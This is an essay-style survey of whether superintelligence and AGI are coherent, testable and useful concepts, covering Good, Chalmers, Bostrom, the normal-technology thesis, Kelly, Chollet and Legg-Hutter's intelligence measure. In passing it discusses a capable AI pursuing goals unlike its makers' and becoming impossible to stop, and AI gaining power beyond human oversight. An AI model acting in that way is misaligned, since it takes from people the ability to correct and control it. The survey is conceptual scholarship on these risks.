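# Is Superintelligence a Coherent and Useful Concept? The Arguments on Each Side

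## What superintelligence and AGI are supposed to mean

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to an earlier stage, at which AI would roughly match people across that range. Neither term has a settled technical meaning. Many arguments that AI could endanger humanity depend on these concepts. The worry is that a system far more capable than its makers might act in ways they could not predict, and that they might be unable to stop it if its goals differed from theirs. Some critics reply that these arguments are flawed from the start because the terms themselves are flawed.

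### Good's machine and the intelligence explosion

The idea of superintelligence is older than the current word for it. The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which begins by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. He defined it as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote this definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

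Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any person and could design even better machines, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop that condition, though Gizmodo printed it. Good also predicted that such a machine would, more probably than not, exist within the twentieth century, a forecast reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth.

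Good's reasoning moves quickly, and the philosopher David Chalmers later slowed it down. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

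1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. The third line is Good's contribution. Suppose an AI+ is more intelligent than its builder by a certain margin. If greater intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, this machine can build a successor that beats it by at least the same margin, and the successor can do the same. After enough rounds, the series reaches AI++.

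The argument depends on that "if", which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He thinks it is plausible but says it may be false. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might allow only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Gains that keep halving like this would never compound to more than about 21 per cent above the starting level, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

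### Bostrom's definition, and the stage before it

The word "superintelligence" is in use today largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel also quote, Bostrom applied it to a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every domain of interest. This is looser than Good's definition, which requires a machine to beat the cleverest person at everything, because Bostrom allows exceptions and does not list the domains. A machine that outperformed every physicist, general and chief executive but was worse than most people at humor could meet Bostrom's definition without meeting Good's.

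Bostrom also drew a picture of how such a system might arrive, which has probably shaped the debate more than the definition has. In it, AI starts far below a human baseline, eventually reaches rough parity with it, and keeps improving until it matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. If it improves further, it attains "strong superintelligence", vastly beyond what contemporary humanity can manage together. Drawing this progress as a single rising line assumes that a machine, a person and several billion people working together can be placed on the same axis.

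AGI belongs near the first crossing. It contrasts with "narrow" AI, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which could beat people at chess but do nothing else. Google DeepMind, in a statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Another common definition is a single system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. These definitions are not equivalent, because plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, and a system could handle most cognitive tasks without being able to do either.

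Good's argument does not strictly need AGI as a stage. Chalmers points out that a system well below human level overall could in principle start the same process of improvement if it were good enough at improving itself or designing successors. He adds that it is not obvious any such system exists, and that humans are the clearest example of designers who could start the process.

### The normal-technology thesis

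The most prominent critics of this picture are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They offer their thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They argue that AI changes the world only when people turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around those products, which takes decades. By their account, factories saw little productivity benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this slow process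 gives people and institutions many chances to steer AI, and they expect humans to keep most of the control.

They contrast this with a worldview in which AI resembles a separate species that is highly autonomous and on its way to superintelligence. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) paired their essay with a prominent example of that worldview, *AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the normal-technology essay, says the other side expects AI that writes its own code to start a cycle in which each model builds a better one. This cycle is a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which AI improves software instead of designing machines.

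In their normal-technology thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that greater capability automatically brings power over the world. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems, where better technical design cannot remove them. They also concede in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

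### Four different charges

In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Incoherence and impossibility are separate objections that call for different replies. Critics also argue that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable and that the terms are unhelpful, and people on both sides often conflate all four objections.

Calling superintelligence incoherent means saying that the word has no consistent meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a self-driving car could not make a valid chess move, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall. Which of the two is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give to chess and to driving, and a different, equally reasonable weighting may reverse the answer. If "more intelligent than humanity" also depends on such a choice, then no system that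 engineers built would settle whether the phrase applied.

An impossible thing can still have a clear description. For example, nobody can build a machine that tells, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop running, but anyone can understand what it would do. The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, counts this kind of limit as one of two that apply to every machine, however intelligent. He holds that no machine can break the laws of physics or compute what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. So superintelligence is impossible if it is defined as the ability to solve any problem. This objection does not apply to Bostrom's definition, which compares the machine only with people, who are subject to the same two limits.

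A hypothesis is unfalsifiable when no observation could count against it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument and complained, in a piece on the IEET website, that the exception for defeaters made it empty. If a defeater is anything that humans or nature might put in the way, the argument amounts to saying that superintelligence will come unless it doesn't. Chalmers's published paper is less open to this objection because it restricts defeaters to things that stop a system from exercising an ability it already has, such as disasters, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. If machines more intelligent than any human had the motive and resources to build better successors, tried, and failed, that would be strong evidence against his third premise. His timetable is harder to test, since "before long" in the paper means "within centuries" and a few decades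 without superintelligence would count for little. Good expected his machine within the twentieth century, and it was not built by then. How easily the idea can be tested therefore depends on how its author states it.

The remaining complaint is that a term can be coherent but unhelpful. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent of people taking the bar exam. That description is clear, the feat is possible, and anyone with the scripts can check it. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the score reveals very little about whether AI can practise law, because the exam rewards recall of subject matter and neglects skills that are harder to test. They also think the concept of AGI is so imprecise that people might not know someone had built it even after the event, in which case a government could hardly use its arrival as a signal to act.

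Defenders who answer one of these charges may leave the others unanswered. Chalmers, for example, knew that many people doubt there is any one thing called intelligence, so he restated the explosion argument without it. His version requires only a specific ability, G, such that systems with more G can build systems with still more, and another ability people care about, H, that rises when G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming and H a particular kind of reasoning. This is a fair reply to the charge of incoherence, at least for the explosion argument, because one can compare programmers without a theory of intelligence. It does not answer someone who thinks G will reach a limit or that returns will shrink with each generation. Chalmers also admits that whether H would follow G is an open question.

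An argument that superintelligence is possible can also fail to show that the concept is coherent. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit of possible intelligence. This addresses the claim that superintelligence is impossible, but a critic who finds "the upper limit of possible intelligence" meaningless has no reason to accept it.

Some of the charges even conflict with each other. Nobody can show that something is impossible until its name has a meaning, and a proof of impossibility would refute the hypothesis, so it could no longer be called unfalsifiable. A critic who wants to make several of these charges has to apply them to different definitions, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor need the qualification "depending on how it is defined".

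### Ranking things and measuring them

Much of the argument over coherence depends on a distinction from measurement theory between ordering things, which only ranks them, and placing them on a cardinal scale, which also measures how far apart they are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* illustrates an ordering with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) by whether one scratches another. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but these equal steps don't reflect equal differences in hardness. Direct measurement shows that corundum is twice as hard as topaz, and diamond nearly four times as hard as corundum. One could renumber the Mohs minerals 1, 5, 70, 71 and so on without losing any information, as long as the order stayed the same.

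Temperature in Celsius carries more information, because the gap between 10 and 20 degrees is the same size as the gap between 20 and 30. Ratios are still not meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero, it is about 10 per cent hotter.

Claims about superintelligence vary in how much of this structure they need. "More intelligent than any human" needs only an ordering. "Greatly exceeds", in Bostrom's definition, needs some sense of the size of a gap. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse needs a scale on which one gap can be compared with another, which is possible with Celsius but not with Mohs. "10 per cent more intelligent" needs a true zero as well. An intelligence explosion also needs numbers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve of exponential growth plots intelligence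 against time, so intelligence cannot be growing exponentially unless it can at least be ordered.

Even a firm ordering would not settle the shape of that curve. Successive machines might score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some test of intelligence. If each score is replaced with the number of doublings since the first machine, the series becomes 0, 1, 2, 3. The order of the machines is unchanged, but growth that looked explosive now looks steady. Chalmers accepts that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admits only measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence, so his argument depends a good deal on that intuition.

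Sometimes systems have no fixed ranking either. If one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some, it ranks higher no matter how anyone weights the tasks. Neither the chess program nor the car is at least as good as the other at every task, so their ranking depends on the weights. Good's machine, which surpasses everyone at everything, would rank above people under any weighting. Bostrom's would too, unless someone gave very heavy weight to the few things it did badly.

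## The normal-technology case against the concept

Writers on the intelligence explosion often illustrate it with a line of species ordered from least to most intelligent, with humans partway along and AI far beyond them. In Part II of *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor redraw such a figure in order to reject it. They object in one sentence that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species by it, let alone to measure it on a single scale. They mostly argue that intelligence is the wrong quantity to look at, even if it could be measured.

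### From intelligence to power

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for AI's effects. It distinguishes power from capability, which is roughly how well a system does the tasks people give it. A program might be able to balance a national electricity grid better than any engineer, but it has no power over the grid if nobody has connected it, whereas a much worse program would have power if it were connected.

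Their evidence is human history. Modern humans can alter the planet's climate and their distant ancestors could not, yet the biological differences between them are small. The added ability came from knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that modern people are, in a sense, already "superintelligent" compared with pre-technological ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor then restate the worry about AI without using the word "intelligence". In their version, growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and enough power leads to a loss of human control. This argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are humanlike or superhuman. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, the attempt to make powerful systems act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable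 systems from gaining that power.

This is a limited argument against the concept. If power is the better thing to study, "superintelligence" is an unhelpful word for studying it, but the word could still have a clear meaning and refer to something possible. Comparing modern with ancient humans also doesn't show how much the brain contributes, because the brain is roughly the same in both. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build up a technology but have not, presumably because the two species think and learn differently. A mind that differed from the human one to a similar degree might build up tools much faster than people do.

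Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised the related objection that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for the best possible forecasting, so there is no particular reason to think they achieved it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that this treats human ability as biological, an idea they reject. They asked whether Alexander thought they expected a savanna-dweller brought to the present to predict elections. In their view, people forecast well because of training, data and tools, all of which can improve. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution fixed the limits of human performance, but it leaves open whether a different sort of mind, given the same training, data and tools, would do better.

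### People who absorb their tools

Narayanan and Kapoor write that human intelligence is special because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences into our own". A chemist with a database, a simulation program and a language model can do things that the chemist could not do alone, and can do more when the language model improves. A person's abilities therefore have no fixed position on a spectrum of intelligence, because they change with the tools available. They conclude that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI.

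Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, whereas most discussions of superintelligence compare it with people without mentioning what tools they have. Because progress in AI also makes the people using it more capable, a breakthrough that looks like AI pulling away from humanity may leave the gap unchanged.

A simple argument also supports their conclusion. A person who has an AI system's answer can always accept it. If the person never makes an answer worse, the pair will do at least as well as the system alone, and better if the person improves on even a few answers. This assumes that adding a person has no other drawbacks.

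Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that human oversight often has drawbacks. If a person must approve every AI decision, they expect that in most cases the person will approve decisions without properly checking them, or the arrangement will lose out to a less safe competitor. They favor looser oversight, such as audits and monitoring that calls a person in when something looks wrong. These methods are less burdensome, but they leave the AI to do more of the work on its own.

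### Incoherent or impossible

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". By September they called it "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition. They made this remark in parentheses, as one of the basic premises behind their views on the economy and safety. They did not say which definitions make it incoherent and which make it impossible, but a dilemma can be reconstructed from their other arguments.

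"AI as Normal Technology" argues that superintelligence is an incoherent concept if it means a position far beyond the human one on a spectrum of intelligence. On its account, no such spectrum exists, and even if one did, people would have no fixed place on it from which to measure "far beyond" because they keep adopting new tools.

Superintelligence could instead mean a system that, acting alone, greatly outperforms people at nearly every real task, even when the people can use any tools, including AI. This definition can be tested, at least task by task. Narayanan and Kapoor think no system will meet it. They expect AI to far exceed human performance, as it does in chess, at relatively few real cognitive tasks. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, hosted by the World Bank, sort the limits on human ability into three kinds: computational limits, as in chess; intrinsic limits,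 as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". Faster calculation helps most when people are limited by how fast they can calculate. It helps less when people already come close to the best possible result, as he and Kapoor say they do in forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. It also helps less when the missing facts have to come from experiments.

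Many definitions fit neither description. Bostrom's compares a machine with "humans" without specifying what tools they have. If it means people without AI, the definition is coherent as long as performance can be compared task by task, and nothing in the normal-technology argument shows that such a machine is impossible. The only objection left is that the comparison is not useful, because people who have AI will not be competing without it. This is presumably why Narayanan and Kapoor deny only that there is a *useful* sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI.

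The essay also uses the word in a sense that avoids both halves of the dilemma. Its policy section warns that restricting who may have powerful AI could lead to designs that enable "superintelligence in the sense of power", meaning systems with growing autonomy, organizational ability and access to resources. That warning makes sense only if superintelligence of this kind is coherent and possible. The dilemma therefore can't reassure readers who fear AI that has gained a great deal of power. Only the separate argument that people can keep capable systems from gaining such power could do that.

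### No wall

Narayanan and Kapoor say repeatedly that they are not predicting that AI will stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in their essay surged, which they found strange. Their forecast of slow change never depended on capabilities stalling, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They also don't claim to know what will follow the period they describe. They suggest that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

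Capabilities can rise indefinitely even if superintelligence is impossible, in two ways. First, they can keep rising towards a limit. A forecaster who halves their avoidable errors every year will always be improving, but will never do better than a forecaster who makes no avoidable errors. Second, a system might improve without limit but never get far ahead of the people who use it, because they improve along with it.

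However, some of the limits they cite don't bear on the definition they are meant to refute. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) discussed the hope that superintelligence will cure cancer. He said the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and that no laboratory can avoid this by computation alone. By his and Kapoor's own distinction, this is a limit on power. A system might be better than every pharmacologist at choosing which compounds to test and still have to wait a decade for the results. Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, so the wait would not disqualify the system.

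His other example was weather. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, tiny errors in measuring it today grow until they swamp the forecast, so no machine will predict the weather precisely a year ahead. Like the limits on computation that Fox describes, this limit would count against Bostrom's definition only if a great many tasks resembled weather forecasting and people were already close to the limit in them. Narayanan claims both, but one would have to check these claims task by task.

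### What the person adds

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the most awkward case for their argument, which is chess. They concede that a person working with a chess machine can hardly do better than defer to it. Their claim that the machine is no better than the pair holds here, but only because the person adds almost nothing.

The argument that a person using an AI can match the AI applies to anyone, however unskilled. A toddler who may ask a grandmaster for every move plays as well as the grandmaster, yet the grandmaster is still the better player in a useful sense. To support a conclusion about people, the argument needs evidence that they contribute something to the partnership, and their ability to use the tool isn't evidence of that.

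AI systems use tools too. Narayanan's team has tested AI agents by having them build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store, which largely involves operating other software. An AI system can also call on other AI systems, and there is no obvious reason it could not hire a person. If people have no fixed place on the spectrum because they can absorb other intelligences, then neither do AI systems that do the same. Comparing people with AI would then mean comparing two groups with much the same members, differing mainly in who gives the orders.

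"AI as Normal Technology" replies that chess is unusual because speed of calculation matters so much in it. It argues that few real tasks need superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts while keeping control of the whole system. This is reasonable but incomplete. People drop out of human-machine chess teams because the machine's moves are better, and slow thinking is only one reason a machine's work might become better than a person's.

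"AI as Normal Technology" gives a better answer in its discussion of jobs. The rules of chess settle what counts as winning, but in most work somebody has to decide what they want, explain it, and judge whether they got it. The paper points out that anyone who has outsourced a software project knows how much of the effort goes into this. Narayanan developed the point in the keynote using software engineering, which he divides into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineer can take responsibility for. AI is shrinking the writing and debugging, which was perhaps a third of the work originally, while the other two parts may be growing.

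Narayanan's team also tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, scoring them on reliability as well as accuracy. Reliability included whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes when its surroundings change slightly, and can tell that it has failed. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that fails unpredictably needs somebody to check its work, so this is real evidence that people were still adding something. But the evidence covers only those models, and Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will keep improving.

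By September 2026, Narayanan was relying less on claims about what AI cannot do. In a Substack note, he set aside the weaknesses in creativity and judgment that his team had found in AI agents doing research, because developers might soon overcome them. He still predicted that automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause an abrupt change. He argued that people can hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but that they will still have "interstitial" work, which falls between the tasks and is hard to formalize.

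If he is right about that, people stay necessary, but it doesn't follow that they match the machine in ability. A client who commissions a bridge decides where it should go and whether the finished bridge is acceptable, but nobody infers that the client is as good an engineer as the designer. The argument about specification mostly supports a claim about who will be in charge, not one about intelligence, though Narayanan and Kapoor care more about the first question anyway.

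The choice of comparison can also produce a disagreement that no amount of progress would settle. In the keynote, Narayanan used a quip by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to illustrate how far AI creativity lags behind human creativity. Four months later, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI's progress in fields with checkable answers had changed his mind about timing, and that he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. If that happened, Patel would say that superintelligence had arrived, but Narayanan could reply that the experts now had the same systems and deny that anything had overtaken the experts.

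### From a definition to a race

The 2026 keynote also changed the argument. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, counts the keynote among the foundational ones, so it is fair to read it as a statement of their view. In it, Narayanan still held that better AI makes people more intelligent, but he also described "a race" between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone. He thought people could ensure that they win it and become "the superintelligences of the future", a goal he called "co-superintelligence". Weston and Foerster (2025) had used the same word at Meta the previous December, in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, for what human researchers and AI might achieve by doing AI research together. They thought this was a safer and more achievable aim than AI that improves itself.

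People could lose this race. If they did, AI systems acting alone would outperform people equipped with AI, which is superintelligence in the sense that the dilemma was supposed to show impossible. Narayanan came close to granting this at the end of the talk, when he said that in some distant future it might become impossible for people to stay ahead, though it was very premature to give up now. He did not present any of this as a retraction. Still, "there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI" is a claim about how things must be, whereas "people can stay ahead if they work at it" is a forecast that depends on what people do, and evidence could count against it.

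The same talk separated superintelligence from three things people often conflate with it: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, and AI that transforms the economy. Narayanan argued that none of the four implies any of the others. He compared the AI community to explorers sailing to Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from far away but need separate names as they get close. Distinguishing the four is useful whatever one thinks of the concept of superintelligence. But the comparison treats superintelligence as one of the islands, which seems at odds with calling it incoherent.

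In the September note he wrote that humans need not approve every task, so long as they can oversee the process as a whole at enough points. He identified "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI in a closed loop, as the point where "this balance of agency can break" and people might lose their lead. He still denied that such a loop would necessarily produce superintelligence.

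In this version of the argument, people stay ahead partly because they refuse to let AI act alone. Narayanan told the conference that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would be dystopian whether or not the AI was aligned, and that preventing it would take policy and politics. In 2025 he and Kapoor had expected market forces to be the main safeguard, supported by regulation, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. That incentive weakens as errors become rarer. If a company found that it could remove people from a process and get the same quality faster, it would have no commercial reason to put them back.

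## The case that intelligence has no single scale

Narayanan and Kapoor rejected in one sentence the idea that species can be ranked on a single line by intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had already argued against it at length in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his site The Technium and in Wired as *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

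### Kelly's missing ladder

Kelly objected that charts ranking minds along one line treat intelligence like loudness in decibels. He compared them to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans. A more accurate chart shows species branching out from a common origin, and bacteria have evolved for just as long as people have. He challenged readers to rank eight animals, including a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. He said zoologists have many measures of particular abilities, but none that settles the order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

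Comparisons between animals are good evidence against a single scale that ranks them all by intelligence, but weaker evidence that "smarter" never means anything. Most people would agree that a gorilla is more intelligent than a clam, even if they disagree about how to rank squirrels and octopuses.

Kelly himself compared AI systems with people across all abilities at once. He predicted that AI systems would exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as even after 200 years of industry no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. To predict this, he must know what doing everything better would look like. The essay therefore claims both that the phrase has no meaning and that nobody will build the thing people use it to describe.

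He supported the second charge with an engineering maxim: designers can't optimize every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. This is true when resources are fixed, but trade-offs within one system don't stop it from surpassing a different system at everything. A modern laptop is full of compromises, yet it outperforms a 1980s home computer at every calculation the older machine could do. Also, Bostrom's definition requires a machine to outperform people, who are not the best possible specialists at most things.

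A single number can be informative even if it doesn't measure a single thing. The writer Magnus Vinding, who doubts that there is any "special intelligence thing", made this point in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017) by analogy with gross domestic product, which depends on countless different activities yet predicts a lot about a country. Statisticians can add haircuts to steel because both have prices. A measure of intelligence would need a similar way to weight chess, driving and conversation, and there is no obvious one.

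### Choosing the weights

Suppose two AI systems are tested on mathematics, driving and conversation. System A scores 90, 40 and 40, and System B scores 60 on all three. With equal weights, B leads by 60 to 56.7. If mathematics gets a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, A leads by 65 to 60. A leads whenever mathematics counts for more than 40 per cent of the total.

Equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. If the laboratory splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and each system does equally well in both halves, there are now four families, and equal weights give A an average of 65. That puts A in the lead, although neither system has changed.

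Even people who agree on the weights could disagree about the ranking, because some might want a serious weakness to count for more than it does in a weighted average. They could use a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, A's geometric mean is exactly 60, so the two systems tie.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point in general terms. Someone could list the kinds of task, weight them, and combine the results to give a system an intelligence level of 3.56 on "Model X". But they argue that there will always be an about equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different result.

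This argument works only when each system is better than the other at something. A third system that scored 95, 70 and 70 would beat both A and B under any of these methods.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) argued against measuring intelligence by adding up scores on particular tasks. Developers can raise a system's skill at a game by building in knowledge of the game or by giving the system more practice. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

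Chollet regards skill as the product of intelligence. Intelligence itself, on his definition, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, he calculates roughly:

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty reflects how much the behavior the task eventually requires differs from the simplest behavior that would have worked in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same game, both with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.8, their priors and experience add up to 0.5 and 1.0. Other things being equal, the first system counts as twice as intelligent on that game.

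Averaging over many tasks gives a single number, but somebody has to choose the tasks and assign each a value. Chollet calls those values subjective and says that human tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He denies that there is an absolute scale for all minds and argues that even human intelligence is specialized. People shown a few points on a map can find a nearly shortest route through them, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which is a useful concept and shows in running, swimming and basketball, but would not prepare anyone for conditions on the surface of Venus.

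Chollet nevertheless accepts that AI could be more intelligent than humans. He sees no reason to think human efficiency is an upper limit, and a system might also cover a broader range of tasks. A person can therefore reject the absolute scale and still think superhuman intelligence makes sense.

Bostrom's definition concerns performance, whereas Chollet's concerns how efficiently a system learns. A system that out-invented every chemist would be superhuman at chemistry, however inefficiently it had learned the subject. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as useful for research and says that others may be valid. His definition matters most for superintelligence when a system meets a situation that nobody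 prepared it for, because stored skill may not help there.

### Strange intelligence

In a forthcoming paper, "The Global Brain Argument", the philosopher Susan Schneider calls chatbots such as ChatGPT "savant systems", meaning AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls well short of them in others. She disputes the expectation that AI will progress from narrow skill to human level and then to superintelligence. If "human level" means behaving like a normal person on ordinary tasks, developers would have to make chatbots worse at some things to reach it. Schneider warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until AI acts just like them might be caught off guard.

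That warning is compatible with a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on Schneider's work, compare the scale to a mountain. Everyone who reaches the summit must pass the three-quarter mark, though by different paths, and a savant system could likewise pass the human level if its strengths and weaknesses balanced out. But they go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

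They give several reasons besides the arbitrariness of weights. The human standard keeps moving, since people treated mastery of chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it. The standard is also centered on one species, although apes presumably have general intelligence too. More fundamentally, they doubt that any one capacity underlies everything people call intelligence. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles. A definition that leaves out vision omits a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

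Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. Because there are so many kinds of goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them, they call intelligence "massively multidimensional". They describe typical human intelligence as "familiar" and AI as "strange", meaning only that AI is less like human intelligence. An octopus's intelligence is stranger to people than a dog's, and AI's is stranger still.

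They say general intelligence is a matter of degree, not that it is unreal. They accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that the unusual errors of image-recognition programs show only a blind spot. Researchers can alter an image in ways that people do not notice but that make a program mislabel it. Critics such as Gary Marcus have cited these errors as evidence that the programs' apparent grasp of concepts is superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. If intelligence were one-dimensional, they suggest, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would be enough to place a program far below people. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody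 infers that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score, which language models have achieved, does not establish that a system has broad abilities.

The admission about chess programs weakens their argument because some comparisons of general intelligence then hold under nearly every choice of weights. If a future machine surpassed people as broadly as people surpass a chess program, it would be more intelligent than people in the same sense.

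Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely. They expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. But this is a forecast about engineering, and the lack of a single scale does not support it. A different architecture is a reason to expect a machine's weak points to differ from a person's, but not to expect them to be below the human level.

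### A measure for every possible environment

The claim that nobody can weight tasks without being arbitrary has a serious rival. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later at Google DeepMind, tried to derive the weights from the theory of computation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed dozens of definitions and took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition is very similar. Legg and Hutter then turned theirs into a formula:

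Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins money for a correct guess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
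- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment about one-millionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

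Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 would be 10, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Because simple environments get more weight in the measure, agents that look for simple patterns first score higher.

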